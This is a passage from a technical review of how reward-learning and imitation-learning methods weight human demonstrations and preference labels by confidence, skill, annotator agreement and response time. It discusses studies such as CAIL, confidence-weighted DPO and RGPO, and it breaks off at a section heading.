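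A person's general level of confidence can carry some information about their ability. Stankov (2018), in *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits*, reports data from 1,727 pupils who took four mathematics tests. Pupils' average confidence on one test correlated with their average confidence on another at 0.67 to 0.83, while their scores correlated at 0.39 to 0.60. More confident pupils also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.67 between confidence and score on the same test. But pupils' confidence in algebra predicted their geometry scores (0.44) slightly better than their confidence in geometry did (0.40). Their confidence ratings seem to have reflected their general ability in mathematics, and little that was specific to geometry.

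Confidence can also vary with personal traits in ways that don't match accuracy. In both of Benwell and colleagues' experiments, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave lower confidence ratings but were no less accurate. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts gave higher ratings but were slightly less accurate. These associations were modest, but a robot that weighted people by raw confidence would shift influence from the first group to the second.

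### Experts and feedback

Experts are not necessarily better judges of their own answers, although weather forecasters are. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, point out that forecasters learn from quick, personal and unambiguous feedback. Experts in other fields may practise for decades without learning which of their judgments were wrong.

Physicians often fall into this second group. When 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed written cases, they got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, which would make a confident mistake harder to catch.

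Confidence is also a poor guide to which physicians are more accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence among medical residents accounted for only 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* examined dermatologists' judgments of possible facial melanomas. The least experienced participants most often called a case difficult and said they were not confident, while the more experienced groups most often called it easy and said they were confident. Accuracy roughly followed the difficulty ratings but did not seem to follow confidence. Participants perfectly diagnosed many of the lesions they called easy, even when they said they were unsure. If this holds elsewhere, a robot might learn more by asking demonstrators how hard a task was than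 how sure they are.

Burgman and colleagues tested whether an observer could use professional standing in place of confidence. They studied 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions in their field. They agreed closely about who the experts were, and self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with colleagues' ratings. Colleagues tended to give higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

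These ratings poorly predicted who would be right. Across the six workshops, the correlation between a specialist's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, with negative values meaning that respected specialists were more accurate. None of the correlations was significant, but with only 13 to 25 participants per workshop, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The average correlation, weighted by number of participants, is about −0.18. Specialists with higher standing may therefore have been slightly more accurate, but standing would account for only about 3% of the variance in accuracy. Every group contained someone who was consistently more accurate than most, and the researchers could find that person only by testing everyone.

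*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Age, title and employer made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration, although people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than those who had not. Specialist knowledge can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists predicted whether other laboratories could repeat published findings. They gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts within their own specialty and 51% of those outside it. The forecasts within their specialty were slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance.

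Feedback seems to make confidence a better guide to accuracy, but only on easy problems. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compared interns who received no feedback with two groups who received either feedback on their performance or what the researchers call information feedback. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy without feedback, 11% with performance feedback, and 22% with information feedback. On difficult cases, it accounted for only 1% or 2% in every group. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a robot could make demonstrators' confidence reports more useful by telling them how they did on simple tasks with known rewards, and that the improvement might not extend to complicated tasks.

 

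Experience can also teach people to withhold judgment. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Those with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often (r = 0.54). They gave fewer wrong answers, but also somewhat fewer right ones. Because the sample included so few experts, the researchers draw this conclusion tentatively.

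### Novices and the Dunning–Kruger effect

Novices have a reputation for being confident when they are wrong, made famous by Kruger and Dunning's claim that people with low ability tend to overestimate it because they are also bad at judging themselves, as *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* quotes Kruger and Dunning's own summary, that people's "incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it".

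The usual evidence for the Dunning–Kruger effect comes from sorting people into quarters by test score and comparing each quarter's average score with its average self-estimate. The bottom quarter greatly overestimates its score, while the top quarter often underestimates its own. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* notes that many researchers have objected to this method.

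The Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear even when novices have exactly as much insight into their own rank as experts. Suppose nobody has any idea how they rank, so everyone guesses the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter's true average is the 12.5th percentile and the top quarter's is the 87.5th, so the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 37.5 points and the top quarter underestimates itself by the same amount. Now suppose everyone thinks they are a little better than average and guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter's error grows to 47.5 points and the top quarter's shrinks to 27.5, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

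Real people know something about their rank, but their estimates are noisy, which pulls the averages in the same direction. Luck on the test adds to the effect, because when a bad day puts someone in the bottom quarter, their sensible self-estimate looks inflated. *Skill and self-knowledge* removed the effect of luck by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with correlations between skill and overestimation of −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. But differences in how well people monitored their answers explained almost none of this pattern and, if anything, slightly weakened it.

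Overconfidence can also be greatest where people know most. Serra and Shanks (2023), in *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, asked students to rank ten subjects by how well they knew them, study facts from each, and predict which facts they would remember. Students remembered more in their better subjects, but their predictions rose even more steeply, so they were most overconfident about the subjects they knew best. Warning them about this tendency did not change it. Grouping the facts by subject encouraged the tendency, so it may help to mix tasks when a robot collects confidence ratings for several kinds.

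A novice with good self-insight may still have confidence that is a poor guide to which of their demonstrations are good, because even an ideal judge with little information about the task has little information about their own mistakes.

### Pooling judgments from people with unequal skill

A robot that weights several demonstrators by confidence is like a group that follows whoever sounds surest. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of people who judged faint visual patterns and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Pairs did better than their better member alone when both had similar sensitivity, but worse when one was much less sensitive.

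The researchers explained this with a model in which each partner conveys how strong their evidence is relative to their own noise, and the pair adds the two readings together. If the partners' sensitivities are d′₁ and d′₂, the sensitivity of the pair is

d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2.

The formula divides by √2 because the pair adds up two people's noise as well as their evidence. The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker member's d′ is more than about 41% of the stronger one's.

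The loss arises because "sure" is weaker evidence when it comes from the weaker partner. In this model, the calibrated log-odds of an answer are the reading multiplied by the person's d′. For the same reading, someone with a d′ of 0.5 should therefore claim a quarter of the log-odds that someone with a d′ of 2 claims. If both partners make this adjustment, the pair's sensitivity becomes √(d′₁² + d′₂²), which is never lower than the stronger partner's. The table shows how often a pair would be right if the stronger partner is right 84% of the time.

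| Weaker partner alone | Pair adding unadjusted readings | Pair adding calibrated log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 69% | 86% | 87% |
| 60% | 81% | 85% |

Calibration makes little difference when partners have similar skill, but when one partner is weak, it determines whether pooling their judgments helps or hurts. Koriat succeeded with pairs whose members were almost equally accurate, so treating their confidence as equivalent carried little risk. With less equal partners, rescaling the ratings as he did would remove not only overconfidence but also a weak partner's justified low confidence.

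Groups can also pool judgments without using confidence. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, participants answered privately, discussed their differences and answered again. Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop, and the plain average of the second answers was generally about as close to the truth as the most respected member's answer, or closer. This comparison favours the group, because the respected member's answers came from before the discussion. Still, an equal-weight average is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows who is most skilled.

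### Teachers with different specialities

One person's skill also varies by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, modelled this in reward inference by letting β depend on both the question and the teacher, the person who supplies the comparisons. Each of their four simulated teachers had a speciality, a region of possible behaviour where β was highest, and β fell along a bell curve for comparisons further from it. In the shopkeeper's case, a gardener would have a high β when comparing routes that differ in flower damage and a low one when comparing routes that differ in traffic noise.

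The researchers used an existing algorithm, PEBBLE, to learn rewards from these teachers' comparisons in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. In the basic version, a random teacher answered each question. In the other versions, the teacher with the most expertise on each question answered it. The researchers also varied how the algorithm chose its questions. The table gives the average final reward over five runs.

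| Teacher | Comparisons | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those the reward models disagree about | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert | Those the reward models disagree about | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert | Those between similar behaviours | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert | A mixture of both | 794 | 939 |

Asking the most expert teacher more than tripled the reward in the walking task. The gain in pole balancing is less certain than the averages suggest, because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations over 330 for both the random and the most expert teacher.

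The choice of questions matters because some comparisons require knowledge from two specialities. If the gardener can judge only one route and the sound engineer only the other, neither can compare the two reliably. Asking about similar behaviours avoids such comparisons, but the algorithm sometimes learns little from the answers, which may explain the poor result in pole balancing.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the true β values when it chose a teacher. They acknowledge that this is impossible with real people, whose expertise can't be observed directly. Their experiment tested which teacher to ask, not how much weight to give each answer, since the reward model treated all answers alike.

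Stated confidence could supply some of the missing information. The evidence on personal habits suggests comparing a teacher's confidence on one subject with the same teacher's confidence on another, so that a general tendency to sound sure cancels out. This comparison would have been partly informative for Serra and Shanks's students, who remembered more in the subjects where they expected to but exaggerated the differences between subjects.

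### Why the most reliable teacher is not always the best one to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that always choosing the teacher with the highest β can be a mistake, because a teacher who never errs reveals nothing about the size of the reward gap between two options. The Fisher information that an answer carries about a gap Δ is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the teacher picks the better option. For a fixed gap, this is greatest when βΔ is about 2.4, which means the teacher picks the better option 92% of the time. If the gap is one unit, an answer from a teacher with β = 10 carries only about a hundredth as much information about its size as an answer from a teacher with β = 2.4.

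Barnett and colleagues tested this in simulation with 21 teachers, whose β values ran from 0 to 4, and a learner that had to work out how much diners cared about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. The learner asked whichever teacher it expected to improve its estimate most. It began with highly reliable teachers, to find out which features were good or bad, and moved to less reliable ones to measure how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher. But the method needs accurate β values, because without them the learner cannot tell whether frequent mistakes come from a small difference in value between the options or from an unreliable teacher.

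*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for asking and let the learner decide when to stop asking and act. It also proposed estimating β by giving every teacher the same comparison repeatedly, which determines the β values up to a common scale factor. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a good teacher from a nearly random one, but too coarse for fine adjustments to their weights. Real people may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

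Later methods let β vary more. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each teacher a separate coefficient for each category of question and chooses the question and teacher together, though its main analysis assumes that the learner knows the coefficients. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, β depends on context and can be negative where a teacher tends to prefer the worse answer. For demonstrations, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) had already estimated how skilled each person was in each situation. Its method learns to copy good behaviour without inferring a reward. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, and could surpass the best demonstrator by combining different people's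 strengths.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some recent work that predicts an annotator's β from personal characteristics, including demographic ones. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may track seniority, education or cultural background, and that a learner relying on biased estimates could stop consulting whole groups of people. They recommend auditing the estimates for bias and setting fairness constraints on how often the learner consults each group. Weighting by raw confidence would carry a similar risk, since anxious people in Benwell and colleagues' experiments expressed less confidence than others who were no more accurate.

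## Methods that weight demonstrations and labels by a confidence score

Most learning algorithms that use confidence leave β unchanged and instead give each piece of data a demonstration weight. The confidence score that determines this weight rarely comes from the demonstrator. Researchers have taken it from classifiers, rankings, the geometry of a robot's movements, small language models and other annotators' votes.

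### Weight against β

Let the reward of an option c be θ · φ(c), where φ(c) lists its features and θ how much each one matters. The robot learns by adjusting θ a little at a time in the direction that makes the observed demonstrations more probable. If demonstration i has weight wᵢ and β is 1, it pushes θ by

wᵢ [φ(cᵢ) − E(φ; θ)],

where E(φ; θ) stands for the average features of the options the model expects the person to choose. If the demonstration has its own coefficient βᵢ instead of a weight, the push is the one that Beliaev and Pedarsani derived:

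βᵢ [φ(cᵢ) − E(φ; βᵢθ)].

The weight and β both multiply the push, but β also changes the prediction inside the brackets. Learning stops when the pushes from all the demonstrations cancel. Doubling every weight doubles every push, so they still cancel at the same θ, whereas doubling every β halves the θ at which they cancel.

Suppose a veteran courier (β = 3) and a new courier (β = 1) have the same reward function, in which the safe route is better by one unit. Over many choices, the veteran takes the safe route 95% of the time and the new courier 73%. The table shows the reward gap a robot would infer from an equal number of choices by each.

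| Weights (veteran, newcomer) | Assumed β (veteran, newcomer) | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.7 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1 | 6, 2 | 0.5 |

Giving the veteran more weight makes the estimate worse here. The robot still assumes β = 1, so it attributes the veteran's consistency to a wide gap, and the larger weight increases that error. With the correct β values, the robot recovers the true gap.

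A low weight also doesn't tell the robot to expect a small gap. If the only evidence is a single choice of the safe route, the best-fitting gap is infinite whether the weight is 1 or 0.1. The low weight only makes it easier for other choices to outvote this one. (If the robot starts with a prior belief about the reward, the overall level of the weights matters too, because it determines how quickly the data override the prior.)

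Weighting suits data in which each demonstration is either a proper attempt at the task or unrelated to it. Suppose some people did the task properly and the rest were testing the joystick. If the score is the probability that a demonstration came from the first group, weighting by it recovers, on average, what the robot would have learned from that group alone. The rationality parameter β suits demonstrators who all pursue the reward but with different amounts of noise.

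### Confidence as the chance that an expert acted

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, defined confidence in this all-or-nothing way. Their methods learn a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and the data are state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what the demonstrator did in it. The confidence q(x) of a pair x is the probability that an optimal policy produced it and not a flawed one. If a share α of all pairs came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives

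p_opt(x) = q(x) p(x) / α,

where p(x) is how often the pair occurs in the whole collection and p_opt(x) is how often it would occur under the optimal policy. Each pair therefore gets a weight of q(x)/α. If a third of the pairs are optimal, a pair with a confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.7 and a pair with a confidence of 0.1 has a weight of 0.3.

This confidence score differs from a person's confidence that an action was right. Suppose every courier, good or bad, starts by leaving through the shop's front door. That step is correct but doesn't help distinguish good couriers from bad ones, so its confidence is one third and its weight is 1. A courier asked about the same step would say "100% sure". A robot that put this answer into the formula would give the step three times its intended weight.

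The researchers built two algorithms on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrators', and rewards the learner for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrators'. GAIL copies flawed demonstrations as readily as good ones.

The first algorithm, 2IWIL, needs confidence scores for only some of the pairs. It trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL with the weights q(x)/α. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step.

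The second algorithm, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores. It mixes the learner's pairs with scored demonstration pairs weighted by 1 − q(x), which represent the flawed policies, and trains the learner until the mixture matches the full, unweighted set of demonstrations. An exact match is possible only if the learner's part of the mixture is optimal. When optimal demonstrations are scarce, the learner makes up little of the mixture and learns slowly, so in practice the researchers fixed its share at 70%, which introduces some bias.

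The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated bodies, such as a four-legged "ant" that has to run. They trained an optimal policy, kept two half-trained versions of it, and collected equal numbers of pairs from all three. In place of human labellers, they used a classifier, trained beforehand on the demonstrations, to score a random 20% of the pairs.

2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat ordinary GAIL by a large margin with the same number of demonstrations. When GAIL was trained only on the scored pairs, weighting them improved its results in every task, but there was too little data to reach the optimal policy. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but still came close to optimal in four tasks. The gains were smaller for a two-legged walker.

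Both algorithms still performed well when the researchers added random noise to the scores in the ant task, so the researchers concluded that the methods could cope with human labellers. But independent random errors are the easiest kind to cope with, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. The errors of Koriat's participants would not cancel, because most participants shared the mistakes they were surest of.

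Wu and colleagues intended the confidence scores to come from a spectator rather than the demonstrator. They argue that judging a performance is easier than giving one, since basketball fans can recognise good play that they could not produce themselves.

### Learning or estimating the weights

A careful demonstrator may give a demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one would give the same demonstration, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, point out. Their method, CAIL, doesn't ask anyone for a score. It needs only a ranking of a few trajectories from best to worst, and it looks for the weights that lead the robot to a reward consistent with that ranking. (The paper calls these weights β, but they multiply the data and are not rationality coefficients.)

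In each round of training, CAIL first makes a trial update of the reward and policy using the current weights. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the trial reward's errors in ranking the trajectories, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Finally, it discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights. The researchers prove that the ranking error never rises from one round to the next if the two objectives would change the model in similar enough directions and the update steps are small enough.

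The researchers ranked 5% of the trajectories in four tasks and compared CAIL with seven other methods. CAIL had the highest average return in all four. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant for a simulated arm reaching for a point (p < 0.001) and a real robot arm moving a bottle past an obstacle (p = 0.02), but not for the ant task (p = 0.14) or a simulated version of the bottle task (p = 0.10). When the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations from the ant task, CAIL's lead there was also significant (p = 0.007).

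The comparison was somewhat unfair to 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. The researchers had no confidence scores, so they spaced scores evenly along the ranking, from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. If nine trajectories are excellent and one is terrible, this labels several excellent ones as mediocre. The result still shows how much these methods depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, which matters for any robot that converts a "4 out of 6" into a weight.

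*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) reuses confidence scores from one robot on another. The method learns to predict confidence for the first robot, then learns to translate the second robot's movements into a shared representation that the same predictor can use. In one test, scores from a seven-joint arm helped train a five-joint arm to reach the centre of a plate. The table shows how often the five-joint arm succeeded when the demonstrations included one kind of failure, and in a harder test with other kinds of flawed demonstrations and less convenient data about the arm's position.

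| Source of the weights | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| No weights (GAIL) | 43% | 21% |
| An existing translation method | 76% | 50% |
| Scores transferred by the new method | 93% | 52% |
| True scores | 100% | 60% |

Using the true scores more than doubled the success rate in both tests, so good weights can help a lot when many demonstrations are failures. In the harder test, the new method's lead over the existing one was small compared with the variation between training runs.

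Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, scored human demonstrations with a geometric rule. A movement gets a high score if it heads almost straight for the target, and the best cut-off angle was between 20 and 60 degrees. Using the scores raised the underlying algorithm's success rate by 40.3% on average. They also found that treating low-scoring movements as examples of what to avoid matched people's intentions better than ignoring those movements.

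The rule is intended for tasks, or stages of tasks, in which the robot should move in a straight line. If the shopkeeper steered the robot around the flower beds, the rule would score the detour as noise, and the robot might learn to avoid the paved path. The score contains an assumption about the reward, which the robot was supposed to learn from the demonstrations.

Other methods estimate the weights from the learner's own progress. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) describes one, BCND, which gives more weight to actions to which the learner already assigns a high probability. If most of the demonstrations are poor, the learner starts by imitating the poor ones and then gives them still more weight. Wang and colleagues' own method uses no scores. It treats every demonstration as unlabelled and, as the learner improves, steers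 it towards the demonstrations it does not yet match.

These experiments show that accurate measures of quality make useful weights. But the demonstrators were never asked how sure they were, so the experiments do not show whether people's reports about their own demonstrations are accurate enough to use this way.

### Strength of preference on a slider

Work on comparisons has come closer to using people's own reports. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the choice between two robot trajectories with a slider that shows how strongly the person prefers one to the other. The slider runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. The model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference reaches a threshold, above which the person moves the slider all the way to the end. It also assumes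 some random error in the position. Because people differ in how readily they use the extremes, the robot estimates the threshold for each person together with the reward.

A strong answer therefore implies a large Δ and leaves the assumed noise unchanged. Answers to "how much better?" and "how sure are you?" belong in different parts of the model, even though the sliders that collect them could look identical. For example, the shopkeeper may be certain that the paved path is only slightly better.

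Asking people for both their certainty and the size of the gap could, in principle, separate β from the gap, which a certainty report alone cannot do. If the shopkeeper is 95% sure of a choice, a reported gap of three units would imply a β of about 1, and a reported gap of one unit a β of about 3. The slider has no fixed units, so this would give only the relative sizes of β across one person's choices, but that is enough to identify the noisier choices. Wilde and colleagues did not ask about certainty, and the calculation would need more precise answers than their participants seem to have given. In pilot trials, the researchers estimated the typical error in the slider's position at 0.35, a sixth of its range.

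In a simulated driving task with ten features, after 20 questions, the similarity between the learned and true reward (1 would be perfect) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 when people could answer only "A", "B" or "about equal". The simulated people had a slider error of only 0.1.

The researchers then ran two studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot to serve a drink. Rewards learned from ten slider answers predicted people's answers to further questions better than rewards learned from ten ordinary choices (p < 0.001). The further questions in the main analysis also used the slider, which may have favoured the slider-trained model. People did not rate the robot's behaviour significantly higher when it had learned from the slider, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

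### Confidence from a smaller language model

AI developers often train chatbots on comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly and needs no separate reward model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, add a confidence weight C. For each pair of answers, the weighted method maximises

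C × log σ(βm),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and m measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the preferred answer and away from the other. The formula has a place for each kind of adjustment: C is a weight, while β sets the scale of m. Afzali and colleagues mention another method, β-DPO, that adjusts β for each batch of data according to its quality.

The weights come from a small language model. The researchers train it on 30% of the human comparisons, and it then chooses the better answer in each of the remaining pairs. If it gives its choice a probability p of being right, the weight is

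C = 2p − 1.

The weight is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the label is right. A coin flip (p = 0.5) gets a weight of 0, and a choice with p = 0.95 gets 0.9. One can read the weight as the label's average value if a right label is worth +1 and a wrong one −1.

The researchers tested the weights with three training methods, two families of language models and three datasets. They measured how often a separate reward model preferred the chatbot's answers after this training to its answers before. The average was 69.1% with the small model's labels weighted, 65.7% with those labels unweighted, and 65.8% with human labels for the same pairs. In a separate set of tests, weighting scored 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of the labels and 67.5% for keeping the top 40%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences for individual datasets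 mean little.

The small model's labels worked as well as people's, which is surprising because they matched the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. One possible reason is that the small model learned what annotators typically prefer, and so left out individual annotators' mistakes. It would also leave out their individual tastes, and an automated judge that had itself learned from pooled preferences would probably not penalise that loss.

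The weights also favour easy pairs, because the small model is most confident when one answer is clearly better. Close pairs can reveal more about trade-offs, but only if their labels are reliable, and the small model is so inaccurate that it is probably close to guessing on them. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to careful human annotators who are torn between two answers.

### Agreement between annotators, and their own confidence

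Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, take their weights from annotators' votes. Their method, RGPO, alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair of answers and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly. It then counts the votes on each pair in proportion to the annotators' estimated reliability. If a share P of the weighted vote goes to one answer, the consistency of the pair is

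s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A final step compresses s into a narrower range, and the result multiplies the pair's contribution to DPO. The table gives the values for five equally reliable annotators, with the compression at a standard setting.

| Vote | Consistency s | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
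| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The researchers also used annotators' stated confidence to filter their main dataset, MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. They removed the comparisons annotators were least confident about and trained a chatbot on the rest. The next table compares this with ordinary DPO and with the parts of RGPO. Each figure is the percentage of answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model on a standard test.

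| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, equal weights | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Least confident comparisons removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Consistency weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Re-estimated preferences only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Filtering by stated confidence improved two of the scores slightly and lowered the third. This is the only experiment in this section that trained on people's statements about their own certainty, but it used comparisons rather than demonstrations and discarded data instead of weighting it. The modest result fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that discarding low-confidence samples generally did not help.

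RGPO gained less from its weights than from its new estimates of the true preferences. Those estimates classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and the method drops ties from training. Consistency weights on their own made little difference or did harm. Making the weights harsher by skipping the compression step, so that a 3–2 vote got almost no weight, lowered the length-adjusted score from 38.3% to 35.5%, which is no better than ordinary DPO and lower than the score with no weights at all.

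It is also unclear how far the method measures the reliability of individual people. Most of the annotators with very low reliability scores in MultiPref had labelled only a few pairs, so their scores were based on little evidence. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the data instead of an annotator's identity. RGPO improved most of the results there as well.

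### Whose preferences the weights remove

Another way to judge annotators is to check whether they agree with themselves. In *Position*, which argues that feedback may not reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

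Giving inconsistent annotators less weight would change the average opinion, though it seems reasonable. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. A chatbot trained on the filtered ratings might therefore refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

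Consistent annotators are not necessarily better judges. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who tries to distinguish degrees of harm has more chances to contradict themselves. Annotators can also honestly rate the same item differently when the judgment is close. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same chatbot answer, which was neutral on whether a celebrity was a good role model. That neutrality could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. Weighting by consistency would discard information about the trade-offs in such cases.

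Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. An audit that checked only whether the weights favoured some demographic groups might therefore miss that the weights had shifted the result towards stricter judgments.

Weights based on agreement with other people remove minority preferences more directly. Suppose seven of the shopkeeper's staff prefer the safe route and three prefer the fast one because they care more about speed. All ten know what they want and choose accordingly. With equal reliability scores, the safe route has 70% of the vote and the pair has a consistency of 0.12. But the three also disagree with the majority on other questions about speed, so a method like RGPO will give them lower reliability scores. If they score 0.5 and the others score 0.9, the safe route's share rises to 81% and the consistency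 to 0.29. The robot then learns more from this pair, even though none of the staff have changed their preferences.

RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference behind the votes. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical summary and do not claim that every question has a single correct answer. However, the training objective treats a person with unusual tastes the same way as a careless one.

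Weighting by stated confidence would not reliably protect unusual preferences either, because the people who hold them are sure of them in some studies and unsure in others. To tell whether a group has different preferences or is just noisy, a designer can fit a separate reward to its choices. If the three members of staff are careless, any reward will fit their choices poorly, but if they care about speed, a reward that favours the fast route will predict their choices well. The robot can then take their preference into account instead of treating it as error.

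## Confidence inferred from response time, movement and fit

A robot can also estimate how sure someone is without asking. It can time their answers, watch how they move, or check how well any of its candidate rewards explains what they did. These signs require no effort from the person, but they are ambiguous. A quick answer can come from someone who cares a lot or from someone who isn't paying attention.

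### A model of choices and their timing

Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose the robot shows the shopkeeper the safe route and the fast route. As the shopkeeper thinks, evidence for the safe route adds to a running total and evidence for the fast route subtracts from it. The total drifts towards the better route at a rate equal to the reward gap Δ, while random noise pushes it up and down. The shopkeeper picks the safe route if the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and the fast route if it reaches −a. The response time the robot records also includes non-decision time, which the shopkeeper spends taking in the question.

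Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this model:

P(better route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ))

mean decision time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ)

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and the mean time is a² when the routes are equally good. The first formula is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 2a, so in this model β measures caution, or how much evidence a person demands before answering. The table applies both formulas to five cases, counting one unit of the model's time as ten seconds.

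| Case | β | Δ | Picks the better route | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chooser | 1 | 1 | 73% | 2.3 s |
| Wide gap | 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.5 s |
| Cautious chooser | 3 | 1 | 95% | 13.6 s |
| Hasty chooser | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.6 s |
| Near-tie | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 s |

βΔ is 3 in both cases, so we cannot distinguish the wide gap from the cautious chooser by choices alone, but we can by response times, because the cautious chooser takes nine times as long.

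However, response times cannot always distinguish inattention from a small reward gap. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes a version of the model in which the drift is the reward gap Δ multiplied by a scaling factor, here called k. The coefficient is then β = 2ak, so a low β can come from haste (a low a) or from taking in little of what is on the screen (a low k). Since k and Δ affect choices and times only as a product, a distracted shopkeeper whose k has halved produces the same pattern of choices and times as an attentive one whose reward gap is half as large.

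### What a fast answer means

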